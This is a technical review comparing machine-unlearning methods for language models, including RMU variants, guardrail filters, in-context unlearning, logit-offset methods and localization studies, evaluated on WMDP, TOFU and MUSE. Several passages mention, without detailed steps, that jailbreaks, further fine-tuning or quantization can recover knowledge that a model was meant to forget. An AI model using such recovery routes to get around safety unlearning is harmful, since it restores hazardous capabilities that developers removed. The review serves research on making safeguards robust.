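RMU uses the same $c$ for every text, and the value that works depends on the layer. When Dang and colleagues kept $c$ at 6.5 in Zephyr-7B and moved the target layer from 3 to 31, RMU worked in layers 3 to 10 and did poorly from layer 11 on. In the early layers, activations on forget-set text start out shorter than 6.5 and grow toward it during training. In the deeper layers they start out longer than 6.5, and training left their length unchanged, so the forget loss never converged. Matching a target shorter than the original activations would also mean shrinking them, whereas RMU was effective because it made activations larger.

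Adaptive RMU sets the target's length separately for each text:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big[\lVert h_\theta(x) - \beta\,\lVert h_0(x)\rVert\,u\rVert^2\big]$$

Dang and colleagues used $\beta = 5$, which makes each target five times as long as its activation. The retain term is the same as in RMU. Their method lowered average accuracy on WMDP biology by a further 13.1% than RMU did in layers 3 to 10, and by a further 15.6% in the deeper layers.

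Adaptive RMU helps much less when the developer has already found a good layer. At layer 7, it lowered biology accuracy from RMU's 28.8% to 23.7% and cybersecurity accuracy from 28.8% to 26.5%, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy from 56.8% to 55.0%. Its main advantage is easier tuning, since one value of $\beta$ can work for many layers, although the developer still has to find that value by trial.

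Both versions push on every feature (each entry in the list of activations), including features that harmless text also needs. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, try to spare those with a variant called SRMU. They average each feature's activation over the forget set, $v_f$, and over the retain set, $v_r$, and compute its importance. The best of their three formulas was

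$$I = \log\left(1 + \frac{v_f}{v_r + \epsilon}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A feature three times as active on forget-set text gets an importance of 1.39, one that is equally active on both gets 0.69, and one that is a tenth as active gets 0.10. SRMU divides these values by the largest, multiplies each by a random sign and a constant, and uses the result as the target in place of $cu$.

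Chen and colleagues tested SRMU on Zephyr-7B with two kinds of retain set, Wikitext and text from the same field as the forget set. The same-field text had a single-word overlap with the forget set of 20.8% for biology and 27.5% for cybersecurity. The WMDP column averages the biology and cybersecurity results.

| Retain set | Method | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Original model | 54.7 | 58.5 |
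| Wikitext | RMU | 28.4 | 56.9 |
| Wikitext | Adaptive RMU | 26.0 | 55.0 |
| Wikitext | SRMU | 27.2 | 57.1 |
| Same field | RMU | 44.8 | 51.9 |
| Same field | Adaptive RMU | 43.5 | 51.2 |
| Same field | SRMU | 37.7 | 52.5 |

With Wikitext, the three methods perform similarly. With overlapping text, SRMU clearly forgets more than the others, but Chen and colleagues' claim that it "remains effective" there is generous, since 37.7% is still well above chance and MMLU has lost six points. The importance map seems to matter more than the random signs. With Wikitext, removing the map cut MMLU to 51.7%, while replacing the signs with random values between 0 and 1, as in RMU, barely changed either score.

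### Prompts and filters

The simplest inference-time methods put an instruction before the user's question or check the model's input or output. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested how well these methods perform on benchmarks designed for fine-tuning methods in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*.

For Harry Potter, the model was prompted to answer as if it had never known the books. On 300 questions, this halved Llama 2 7B's familiarity score, which GPT-4 assigned on a scale from 0 to 5, but 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered the score further. Larger models followed the instruction more faithfully, and GPT-4 with the prompt did better than all the Llama models, including the fine-tuned ones. The prompt also lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a commonsense test unrelated to the books, from 57.7% to 18.9%. Fine-tuning for 120 steps lowered it only to 55.7%.

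A prompt had no effect on answers about TOFU's invented authors, so Thaker and colleagues filtered the output instead, using a second model to check whether each answer contained information about anyone on a list of names. With 20 authors to forget, GPT-4 as the filter blocked 92.2% of the answers about them, and the system still answered 99.5% of the other questions correctly. With Llama 2 7B as the filter, it answered only 21.2% of the other questions correctly. Training a small classifier on top of Llama raised that to 93% and blocked 97% of the answers about the authors to be forgotten.

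Searching for the author's name did about as well as GPT-4, at 92% and 100%. This result reflects TOFU's design more than the quality of the filters, because nearly every question names exactly one author. None of these filters would pass TOFU's comparison with a retrained model, but Thaker and colleagues argue that an ordinary user never has one to compare with.

On WMDP, they used Zephyr-7B and filtered the questions, since a single-letter answer gives an output filter nothing to check. Llama 2 7B judged whether a question about biology or computing would suit a general college exam. If the question was judged unsuitable, the system instructed Zephyr to give a random wrong answer. They also tried a single instruction to answer incorrectly if the query could help create a weapon.

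| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 52.4 | 65.0 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 25.9 | 45.0 |
| Instruction | 48.7 | 39.8 | 46.1 | 41.6 | 66.0 |
| Filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 56.6 | 48.2 | 64.0 |

RMU causes far more forgetting, but the filter does much less harm to performance on neighbouring subjects. The filter's errors are also easy to locate, since they come from a separate classification step that a developer can inspect and improve. These figures are for an easy case, because Thaker and colleagues assumed users who ask ordinary questions and don't try to trick the system.

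### Wrong labels in the prompt

*In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2023) uses the prompt to cancel the effect of particular training examples. Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model to label film reviews, and the writer of one positive review asks for its deletion. The company starts every prompt with that review and the wrong label, "negative", adds two to six other reviews with their correct labels, and ends with the review to be labelled. The wrong label lowers the model's confidence on the deleted review, and the correct labels keep the wrong one from distorting other predictions.

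Pawelczyk and colleagues measured forgetting with a membership inference attack. They set it to wrongly flag 1% of the examples the model never trained on as training data, so after perfect unlearning it would also flag only 1% of the unlearned examples. On Bloom, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, their method came closer to this ideal than gradient ascent in 14 of 16 cases. Gradient ascent kept higher accuracy on new examples when there were few deletions, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 20 deletions.

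The method works less well outside classification. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, ten deletions reduced the attack's success from 2.47% to 1.40%, but accuracy fell from 72.2% to 60.3%. With five deletions, accuracy fell by only 3.3 points. The prompt also gets longer with each request, which Pawelczyk and colleagues say rules out large deletion requests.

*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) objects that flipping labels tests classification rather than knowledge, and that producing wrong outputs isn't forgetting. A more practical problem for privacy is that the operator has to keep the data it was asked to delete and send it to the model with every query, so an attacker who extracts the prompt also gets the data. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest the method as a patch until the developer can update the model, which seems a sensible limit on its use.

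### Corrupted embeddings

In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Chris Yuhao Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) let the model answer a corrupted version of the question, because a filter that returns a fixed refusal falls short of the retraining ideal. A small classifier estimates whether the prompt concerns the forgotten topic. If it does, the system alters the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens before the first layer. Changing the first number in each token's list is enough. The system leaves all other prompts unchanged.

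The developer has to choose the strength of the corruption, $\sigma$. The method adjusts it to minimize $d(\sigma)$, the gap between the model's scores and an estimate of what a retrained model would score. It tries a slightly stronger and a slightly weaker corruption, and moves $\sigma$ toward whichever gives the smaller gap:

$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma - \eta\,\frac{d(\sigma+\mu) - d(\sigma-\mu)}{2\mu}$$

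Here $\mu$ is the size of the trial change and $\eta$ is the step size. The procedure needs only the model's scores, not gradients through its weights, so unlike fine-tuning, it doesn't need more compute as the number of parameters grows. Chris Yuhao Liu and colleagues applied it to 100 models with 0.5 billion to 236 billion parameters and reported almost no side effects on general or closely related topics.

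That test is impressively broad, but the scores on forgotten topics need careful interpretation because, on multiple-choice tests, the developer can set the target to the score expected from guessing. A score near chance then shows that the tuning reached its target, and it depends on the classifier detecting the question.

### Subtracting a helper model's scores

The last place to intervene is in the model's raw token scores, called logits. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, start with two identical copies of a small model. They freeze one and train the other, then add the difference between their logits to those of the large model:

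$$l_{\text{combined}} = l_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(l_{\text{trained}} - l_{\text{frozen}})$$

At first the two small copies give the same output, so the difference is zero. Training applies an ordinary unlearning loss, such as gradient ascent, to the combined output but updates only one of the copies. Qiu and colleagues mistakenly describe the method as training both.

Huang and colleagues tested it on TOFU with 10 authors to forget. They tuned each method until its answers about those authors overlapped with the correct ones about as much as a retrained model's did, then compared the damage elsewhere. These are the overlap scores with gradient ascent as the loss:

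| | Forgotten authors | Other invented authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.6 | 96.3 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Retrained model | 38.9 | 95.8 | 89.5 | 85.5 |
| Large model fine-tuned | 38.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 80.2 |
| Offset added | 38.6 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 82.1 |

The offset did far less harm to answers about real authors, but more to answers about the other invented authors. Its overlap scores for those invented authors were also worse with the three other losses that Huang and colleagues tried. Leaving the large model's weights unchanged doesn't protect its utility if the correction is imprecise.

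Ji and colleagues, in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), train a single helper model to do the opposite of unlearning, so that it memorizes the forget set and forgets the retain set. They then subtract its logits from the large model's. On a topic in the forget set, the helper gives the right answer a high logit, so subtraction makes that answer less likely. On other topics, the helper should give every token the same logit, so subtraction leaves the probabilities unchanged.

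The helper avoids gradient ascent's unbounded loss because memorizing a small forget set is ordinary training. Ji and colleagues argue that offset unlearning still has this problem because it trains the small model with the usual unlearning losses. Qiu and colleagues say the reversed version is more efficient and produces fewer degenerate outputs. Offset unlearning also needs access to the large model's logits and, as Ren and colleagues note, small models that share its tokenizer.

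### The cost of leaving the weights alone

When a classifier passes a prompt through unchanged, the user gets the original model's answer, so a precise classifier barely reduces utility. A general instruction or a logit correction affects every query and can reduce utility substantially, as the HellaSwag and TOFU results show. All these methods leave the knowledge in the model, so anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the prompt, classifier or helper.

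How much this matters depends on who has access to the weights. Thaker and colleagues argue that unlearning makes sense for privacy only if the developer has never released the weights, since nobody can recall public copies. If the weights are private, users see only outputs, which a filter can control as well as fine-tuning can. They add that fine-tuning hasn't proved harder to reverse than filtering. Li and colleagues' own test of RMU supports this claim, although an attacker has to train the model again to reverse RMU and can just leave out a filter.

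## The surveys of 2024: Liu and colleagues and four others

Thaker and colleagues saw little reason to prefer fine-tuning to a filter as long as the weights stay private. Liu and colleagues lean toward fine-tuning. Their survey, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2025, is as much an argument as a review, and they ran no comparison of methods for it. They judge that input-based methods may not produce truly unlearned models, that localization is promising, that researchers underrate influence functions, and that developers should train unlearned models against attackers. Each judgment rests on a few cited studies, several of them their own.

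### How Liu and colleagues sort the methods

Model-based methods change the model's weights or add parts to its architecture, while input-based methods change only the model's input. Most research concerns model-based methods. Of the 22 studies in the survey's table, only three are input-based (wrong labels in the prompt, guardrails and corrupted embeddings).

Liu and colleagues review three groups of model-based methods:

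- **Gradient ascent and its variants.** These include NPO and relabelling, which means fine-tuning the model on replacement answers. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), for example, swapped "Quidditch" for "Skyball" to make Llama 2 forget Harry Potter. (The survey describes relabelling as making the replacement answers less likely, which is backwards.)
- **Localization-informed methods.** These look for the layers, neurons or weights that matter most for the target knowledge and change only those.
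- **Influence functions.** These estimate how a model would differ if it had never seen a given training example.

A method can belong to two of these groups. For example, it can use localization to choose which parts of the model to change and gradient ascent to change them. RMU belongs to none of the groups, although the survey's table lists it. The input-based group includes Thaker and colleagues' guardrails, even though on TOFU they filtered the model's output. The grouping is mainly useful for telling whether a method needs access to the weights.

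The survey is more helpful on what it calls the unlearning scope, the boundary between what the model should forget and what it should keep. Someone who wants a model to forget Harry Potter may mean the text of the novels, or everything about the character, including what the model learned from blogs and news articles. Liu and colleagues recommend testing both sides of the boundary with hard cases. The hard cases inside it are reworded, multi-step or translated questions, since a model that has unlearned something in English may still reveal it in another language. Those outside it are questions on closely related topics, such as econometrics for a model that has unlearned economics. Many of the studies in the table fell well short of this. One had no test of forgetting, another had no test of utility, and 12 have no entry for efficiency.

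### Whether input-based methods are weaker

Liu and colleagues claim that input-based methods may not yield truly unlearned models, which is hard to dispute because the original weights are still there. They also claim, by analogy with earlier work on adversarial inputs (inputs altered to make a model fail), that these methods could be less effective at unlearning than model-based ones. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues showed that some defences against adversarial inputs worked only by hiding the gradients that attackers used in their search. Attackers who worked around this broke the defences. Liu and colleagues expect prompts and filters to give the same false sense of security. They cite two 2024 papers, by Łucki and colleagues and by Shumailov and colleagues, to support the point that such methods remain open to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

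A few paragraphs later, they cite the same two papers as evidence that existing unlearning methods in general are open to jailbreaks. They also cite attacks that recovered forgotten content by training the model further, and a case in which an unlearned model reproduced copyrighted text after quantization, which stores the weights with less precision. These attacks undo changes to the weights, so the evidence suggests that both kinds of method are fragile but doesn't establish that input-based methods are weaker.

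The WMDP results give the claim some support, since RMU caused much more forgetting than Thaker and colleagues' filter. But Liu and colleagues themselves accept that guardrails can match fine-tuning in tests.

### Why Liu and colleagues favour localization

Liu and colleagues expect localization to reduce the computation unlearning requires, improve the trade-off between forgetting and utility, and show where in the model the unlearning took place. They think it will suit future models built from separate modules. They also expect it to reduce the computation adversarial training requires and make influence functions more accurate, so two of their other recommendations partly depend on it.

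They cite five studies, which use four techniques:

1. Meng and colleagues (2022) and Patil and colleagues (2024) used causal tracing. The researcher adds noise to the model's representation of a name so that it no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations piece by piece to see which ones bring the answer back.
2. Yu and colleagues (2023) compared gradients on pairs of sentences that differed only in a gendered pronoun. They then retrained the weights that seemed responsible for the bias.
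3. Wu and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that respond to private information and set their activations to zero.
4. Jia and colleagues (2024) introduced WAGLE, which scores each weight by how much changing it should help forgetting, minus how much it should hurt the retained knowledge.

This was thin support for a claim about models that generate text. *SIMU* (2025) points out that most localization studies experimented on masked language models such as BERT, which fill in blanks, and that few had explored whether the results carry over to models that generate text word by word. According to *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models*, the studies by Yu and by Wu both have this limit. Wu and colleagues also tested only names and phone numbers, and utility dropped significantly as the forget set grew. Patil and colleagues' results were partly a warning, because they could still extract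 "deleted" facts from the model's hidden states.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues had given another warning in 2023, when they tested whether causal tracing helps researchers choose where to edit a fact. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as showing that successful editing doesn't depend on targeting the places that localization identifies. Hase and Bansal also co-wrote Liu and colleagues' survey.

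Other evidence looked better at the time. *To Forget or Not?* (2024) introduced MemFlex, which uses gradients to find the parts of a model where the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep diverge. When Llama 2 7B unlearned copyrighted text, MemFlex preserved the other knowledge throughout training, while the methods it was compared with badly damaged that knowledge. The paper credits this to precise localization. But changing fewer weights may do less damage wherever those weights are, so a fair test would compare MemFlex's region with an equally large one chosen at random.

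### Unlearning in randomly chosen regions

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, made that comparison. (They are a different team from the one behind MUSE.) They worked with the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that researchers think stores most facts. Its output is a weighted sum:

$$M(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that enters the MLP, and each $v_i$ is a value vector, a fixed list of numbers learned in training and stored in the weights. The coefficient $m_i(x)$ sets how strongly $v_i$ contributes for that input. On this view, unlearning a fact means changing the value vectors that encode it.

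Lee and colleagues used NPO to make two models unlearn 10% of TOFU's authors. They used each localization method to select 10% of the value vectors and updated only those, then did the same with a random 10%. Besides MemFlex and WAGLE, they tested a simpler method, Activations, which selects the vectors that contribute most on the forget set.

They scored the results in two ways. The first, the trade-off score, is the area under a curve of retention against forgetting, both measured by how much of an answer the model needs to see before it can complete the rest. They got the points on the curve by mixing the weights of the original and unlearned models in different proportions. The second score is TOFU's forget quality when model utility has dropped to 95% of its original value. Higher is better for both scores.

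| Vectors updated | Llama 3.1 8B: trade-off | Llama 3.1 8B: forget quality | OLMo 2 7B: trade-off | OLMo 2 7B: forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | −20.4 | – | −21.1 |
| Random | 0.529 | −14.9 | 0.582 | −14.1 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.8 | 0.542 | −14.4 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −16.0 | 0.508 | −16.5 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.6 | 0.517 | −15.2 |

Random selection did better on both scores with both models. Lee and colleagues had adapted MemFlex and WAGLE to choose value vectors, so this didn't quite test the methods as published. They therefore also ran WAGLE on Llama in its original form, which scores individual weights and updates the top 80%. Choosing weights at random still did slightly better on the trade-off (0.536 against 0.532) and clearly better on forget quality (−11.4 against −13.5). When they updated only 5% of the vectors, or used RMU's loss instead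 of NPO's, WAGLE did better than random selection by 0.005 on the trade-off but worse on forget quality.

These results could simply mean that the localization methods look in the wrong place. To find out whether the right place would help, Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew where the facts were:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the TOFU authors to keep, updating all the weights. This gave them the ideal that unlearning should reach.
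2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the authors to forget, so everything the model learned about these authors had to be in that region.
3. They unlearned the authors by updating either that region or an equally large one elsewhere.

They repeated this with five random seeds, two models and four losses: NPO, DPO, RMU and a weighted form of gradient ascent. In the resulting 16 comparisons of average scores, the correct region scored higher in nine and the wrong one in seven. No difference was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). With NPO on Llama, for example, the trade-off score was 0.619 in the correct region and 0.625 in the wrong one.

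Five seeds are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the gaps were both insignificant and small, with an average absolute difference in the trade-off score of at most 0.018.

Lee and colleagues then considered whether the losses caused this result. All four depend on the model's outputs or activations, so training might not use the correct region even when it can update it. They replaced the loss with one that pulled each layer's MLP output directly toward that of the ideal model. Updating the wrong region reproduced those outputs about as well as updating the correct one. A network this large can apparently cancel a fact in many ways, most of which don't involve the weights in which the fact was learned.

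Ren and colleagues cite this experiment as a challenge to the core assumption of localized unlearning. It is a strong challenge, but Lee and colleagues confined the facts to one region artificially and studied only MLPs. The forget-quality scores are negative, so they must be logarithms of TOFU's p-value. The best average in the controlled experiment was −8.6, well below the usual threshold of 0.05, which corresponds to −1.3 in base 10 or −3.0 with natural logarithms. At 95% utility, the test could therefore still distinguish the unlearned models from retrained ones, whichever region was used. Lee and colleagues also did not test whether the facts came back after further training, where the location might matter more.

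### Localization and relearning

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) hypothesizes that unlearning is more robust when it changes the step where a model looks up a fact. This lookup happens in certain MLP layers, and later components extract the relevant attribute from the result. If a developer changes only the extraction step, the fact remains in the network and an attacker may find another way to read it out. Causal tracing, a method for locating components with a large effect on the output, may not find the lookup step.

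Boglioni and colleagues tested relearning directly. They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture that included profiles of 1,200 invented people. They divided the profiles into six groups and let each group update only its own 5% of the eligible weights, chosen at random. Ordinary text could update all the weights. The people to forget came from three of the groups and the people to keep came from the other three, so the personal details of the two sets were stored in different weights.

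They then measured whether unlearning methods change the weights that hold the target details. A score of 1 means the changes pick out those weights perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored 0.515, and neither MemFlex nor AlphaEdit, a fact-editing method, was precise. An "oracle" that used plain gradient difference but was given the weights to update scored 0.915. It unlearned the details slightly better than SimNPO and did less damage to the model's general ability.

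For the relearning test, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details, then asked up to 200 times for the details of each of 100 forgotten people. MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked a large share of the email addresses, SimNPO leaked fewer, and the oracle leaked the fewest. But SimNPO did as well as the oracle on phone numbers and driver's licence numbers.

This is encouraging for localization, but it doesn't overturn Lee and colleagues' result. The oracle and the methods it was compared with used different losses, so its advantage may not come from location alone, whereas Lee and colleagues compared regions under the same loss. The design also favoured the oracle, because the people the model was meant to remember had their own weights, which the oracle did not change.

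The two experiments suggest that localization could make forgetting more robust if a developer knew where the knowledge was stored and it was separate from everything else. Boglioni and colleagues tested existing methods and none found the right weights, and ordinary training may not separate knowledge so neatly. They suggest that developers confine sensitive data to particular weights during training, but it is too late to do this for existing models.

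The choice of weights is still disputed. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (September 2026) treats it as an open problem and asks whether it should change during unlearning.

### What became of influence functions

An influence function approximates the effect of retraining without one example. If $\theta$ is the trained model's weights and $\theta_{-z}$ is what they would have been without the example $z$, then

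$$\theta_{-z} - \theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$, and $H$ is the Hessian, a table of how the gradient of the average training loss changes with each weight. Without $H^{-1}$, the right-hand side would be an ordinary gradient-ascent step. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ makes that step smaller in directions where changing the weights would quickly raise the average training loss.

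Liu and colleagues say that few researchers use influence functions on language models because inverting the Hessian takes too much computation, and the shortcuts that avoid a full inversion make the estimate less accurate. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it has about 49 billion billion entries.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless think that researchers underestimate influence functions, citing one study, by Jia and colleagues (2024). Jinghan Jia and Sijia Liu co-wrote both the survey and the study. Jia and colleagues turn the single correction into a series of small ones, using Sophia, an optimizer that approximates the Hessian at each step with little computation. According to the survey, this made unlearning more effective than ordinary first-order training did. Liu and colleagues add that the errors would shrink if developers applied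 influence functions only to the weights that matter for unlearning, but they offer no experiment to support this.

By June 2025, influence functions remained in use mainly as a way to improve other methods. Ren and colleagues give them no separate category. They list Jia and colleagues' method under gradient ascent, as a variant that uses second-order information, along with another that uses curvature to protect the weights that matter most for retained data. This grouping makes mathematical sense because the influence-function formula is a gradient-ascent step with a correction. The earlier survey was right about the value of curvature, at least on the evidence of Jia and colleagues' study, but there is little evidence for the claim that influence functions themselves deserve more use. The suggestion about selected weights is weaker still, because it assumes that developers can find those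 weights.

### Training against an attacker

Because attackers can often recover unlearned information, Liu and colleagues propose involving an attacker in the training. In the notation of their common objective, the idea would be

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_f)\in D_f}\Big[\max_{a\in A}\,\ell(y_f \mid a(x);\theta)\Big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

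where $A$ is the set of ways in which an attacker can alter a prompt. At each step, the attacker looks for the alteration $a$ that does most to stop the model from giving the desired response $y_f$. The developer then adjusts the weights so that the model gives that response even to the altered prompt. The retain term stays the same.

The survey cites two studies that come close to this. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) trained against an attacker who fine-tunes the model to restore the knowledge, which the formula above doesn't cover. Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained against jailbreaks, but for an image generator. Liu and colleagues admit that the approach has received little attention and that it requires more computation, since each training step includes an attack. They hope to reduce the computation by updating only a small, localized part of the model. If Lee and colleagues are right,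 the developer might be able to choose that part at random, at least for ordinary forgetting.

The argument for adversarial training is more convincing than the evidence. Ordinary unlearning optimizes the model's responses to the prompts in the forget set, so there is no particular reason for it to work against prompts designed to defeat it. But training against one attacker doesn't guarantee protection from another with a different method.

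### The row of commas

Liu and colleagues include a table of sample responses from unlearned models. All but one of the examples use NPO. On TOFU, the original model gives an invented author's name as Edwar Patrick Sullivan, while the unlearned model gives it as John Smith and adds "sierpni 1936". On MUSE, when prompted with the start of a news story about Russian attacks in Ukraine, the original model continues the story and the unlearned model produces a row of commas. The unlearned model also produces a row of commas when prompted with a passage from Harry Potter.

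They explain that NPO encourages responses that differ from the original model's, so the result may contain very little information. That is true of the loss, but the commas are still not a good result. Liu and colleagues themselves call retraining the gold standard, and a model retrained without the story would still know about the war and would continue with a plausible guess. The commas may also indicate that the model assigns the real text an abnormally low probability, which is the kind of leak that MUSE tests for.

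The output resembles the repeated characters that Yao and colleagues' gradient-ascent models produced. NPO largely avoided this kind of collapse on TOFU. The two samples show that a bounded loss doesn't guarantee readable output, but not how often NPO fails this way on MUSE or whether different settings would have prevented it.

The table's one example without NPO comes from a model trained to refuse. When asked how to take revenge on a friend, it responds that it can't help with the topic. That is a sensible response to a harmful request, though a refusal can also reveal that the developer has removed something.

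### Digital forgetting

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues finished the preprint of *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* in April 2024. They group methods by where the change takes place:

- **Global weight modification** can change every weight. It includes SISA, gradient ascent and training on replacement answers.
- **Local weight modification** changes selected weights, for example by switching off certain neurons.
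- **Architecture modification** adds layers or transformations to the model.
- **Input/output modification** treats the model as a black box.

This division is more informative than Liu and colleagues' two-way division because it separates added layers, which can be removed, from changes to the existing weights. But some methods fit it poorly too. The local group includes task vectors, even though subtracting one from the original model can alter every weight. A developer obtains a task vector by fine-tuning a model on unwanted material and recording the change in its weights.

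The survey also compares 22 methods by the strength of their guarantee, their effect on utility and their cost. It defines the guarantee by the distance between two probability distributions over models:

$$\text{Dist}\big(P(\text{unlearned model}),\; P(\text{retrained model})\big) \le t$$

These are distributions because training involves chance, so the same procedure can produce different models. An exact guarantee means the distance is zero, and an approximate one means it is at most an acceptable threshold $t$. A weak guarantee covers only the model's outputs.

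| Guarantee | Number of methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | SISA |
| Approximate | 12 | Gradient ascent, task vectors, switching off neurons |
| Weak | 7 | Added unlearning layers, in-context unlearning |
| Weak or none | 2 | SISA variants that retrain only added parts |

The label "approximate" is generous because most of the literature offers no provable guarantee, as Blanco-Justicia and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody has established a value of $t$ for gradient ascent on a language model. In practice, the label means that a method changes the weights and that its developers tested the result.

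Blanco-Justicia and colleagues give higher utility ratings to methods that intervene least. They rate SISA and gradient ascent "medium to low" and in-context unlearning "high". These ratings summarize different experiments, and they say that the variety of datasets, models and measures makes a fair comparison "impossible". For example, in one test a SISA variant reached 80.7% accuracy in 146 seconds, while full SISA took 1,733 seconds to reach 83.3%, but the researchers used BERT on classification tasks and didn't measure forgetting.

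Blanco-Justicia and colleagues' practical advice is sounder than their ratings. They recommend input or output changes as a quick fix, fine-tuning or local changes for the medium term, and retraining without the problematic data in the long run. They add that any method that fixes the output, even one that treats the model as a black box, can stop a model from producing toxic text or copyrighted passages, but a request under the right to be forgotten requires removing the knowledge from the weights.

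This strengthens Liu and colleagues' objection to input-based methods by specifying when it matters. In one example from their survey, the US Federal Trade Commission called for the destruction of a weight-loss app from WW International because the underlying model contained health information that the company had obtained illegally from children. A regulator that wants the whole model destroyed is unlikely to accept a filter instead.

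The purpose also affects what a test should look for. Copyright protects the wording of a text and not the facts in it, so checking for copied passages may be enough. Privacy covers the information itself, so a model meant to forget that someone was born in Paris fails if it says they were born in "the city of light" instead. By this reasoning, making a model forget everything about Harry Potter goes further than copyright law requires.

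Blanco-Justicia and colleagues are nearly as hopeful about localization as Liu and colleagues, and for much the same reason. They expect modular models to make local changes permanent, lightweight and harmless to utility. The surveys' agreement adds little evidence, because both draw on the same studies by Yu and by Wu.

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which Pochinkov and Schoots (2023) removed neurons that mattered more for writing code than for other tasks. The models got much worse at coding but hardly lost other abilities. The method worked less well on smaller models. A broad skill may be easier to locate than a single fact, but Lee and colleagues' experiment on invented authors doesn't settle whether it is.

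### The three other surveys

Qu and colleagues' distinction between classification and free text matters when judging evidence like the SISA test above, because success at classification doesn't show that a model will keep a fact out of an open-ended answer.

Zheyuan Liu and colleagues' survey covers multimodal models. Sijia Liu and colleagues mention them only briefly, when they ask whether a language model's unlearning still works once the model becomes part of a vision-language model.

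Xu's *Machine Unlearning for Traditional Models and Large Language Models* covers definitions, types of methods and evaluation criteria. Xu's main criticism is that evaluation methods are too limited to show that unlearning remains effective in the long term.

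## Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025: a table rating ten kinds of method

In *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) rate ten kinds of method as low, medium or high for how well they remove knowledge, how much damage they do and how many resources they use. The table is convenient for developers choosing a method, but most of its ratings combine experiments that used different models, tasks and attacks. Geng and colleagues also rate gradient ascent "High" for robust forgetting, although they describe elsewhere how unlearned knowledge can return.

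Geng and colleagues posted the survey on 22 February 2025 and a revision on 31 May. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, which lists Li before Geng, appears to be the same survey under another title, since it has the same objective, test settings and groups. In November 2025, the computer science bibliography dblp still listed the survey by Geng and colleagues only as a preprint.

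### The four groups

**Direct fine-tuning** trains the model further without first selecting which part of it to change. Besides gradient ascent, preference optimization and relabelling, the group includes reinforcement learning, which gives the model's outputs a numerical reward and makes high-reward outputs more likely. Kassem and colleagues (2023) used this in DeMem, where the reward was higher when the model's continuation of a forget-set passage was less similar to the original. The model therefore learned to paraphrase, which is more useful for protecting copyright than privacy.

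**Localized parameter modification** covers two rather different things. One is representation engineering, which mostly means RMU and its adaptive version. The developer chooses the layers as a setting and doesn't search for the place where the knowledge is stored. The other is locate-then-unlearn, which does involve a search. Wu and colleagues (2023), for example, give each neuron $w$ a privacy score:

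$$\text{Att}(w) \approx \frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\partial\, p\big(y \mid x,\, \tfrac{j}{m}\beta\big)}{\partial w}$$

Here $\beta$ is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt $x$, and $p$ is the probability that the model outputs the private information $y$ when the activation is set to a fraction of $\beta$. With $m = 20$, the procedure raises the activation to its normal level in 20 equal steps and measures at each step how strongly the neuron affects the probability. The neuron's score is the average of these measurements multiplied by $\beta$. Neurons with high scores contribute most to the leak.

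An **auxiliary model** is a second model that the developer trains on the forget set and then uses to correct the original. This group of methods includes task vectors and contrastive decoding, which is the survey's name for Ji and colleagues' method of subtracting the auxiliary model's logits.

Knowledge distillation uses the helper to construct a "teacher", whose output the model learns to imitate. Wang and colleagues (2024) compute the teacher's logit for each token like this:

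$$l_{\text{teacher}} = l_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,\max\big(0,\; l_{\text{helper}} - l_{\text{original}}\big)$$

If training on the forget set raised a token's logit from 5 to 8, the token probably belongs to the material to forget. With $\alpha = 1$, the teacher's logit for that token is $5 - 3 = 2$. If the helper's logit is instead 4, the maximum is zero and the teacher's logit stays at 5. The teacher therefore suppresses only the tokens whose logits rose with training on the forget set.

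**Input/output-based unlearning** includes prompts with wrong labels, corrupted embeddings and filters.

The grouping clearly shows which tools a developer needs. It is less helpful for telling whether a method removes the knowledge from the weights, because it puts contrastive decoding and distillation together even though only distillation retrains the original model.

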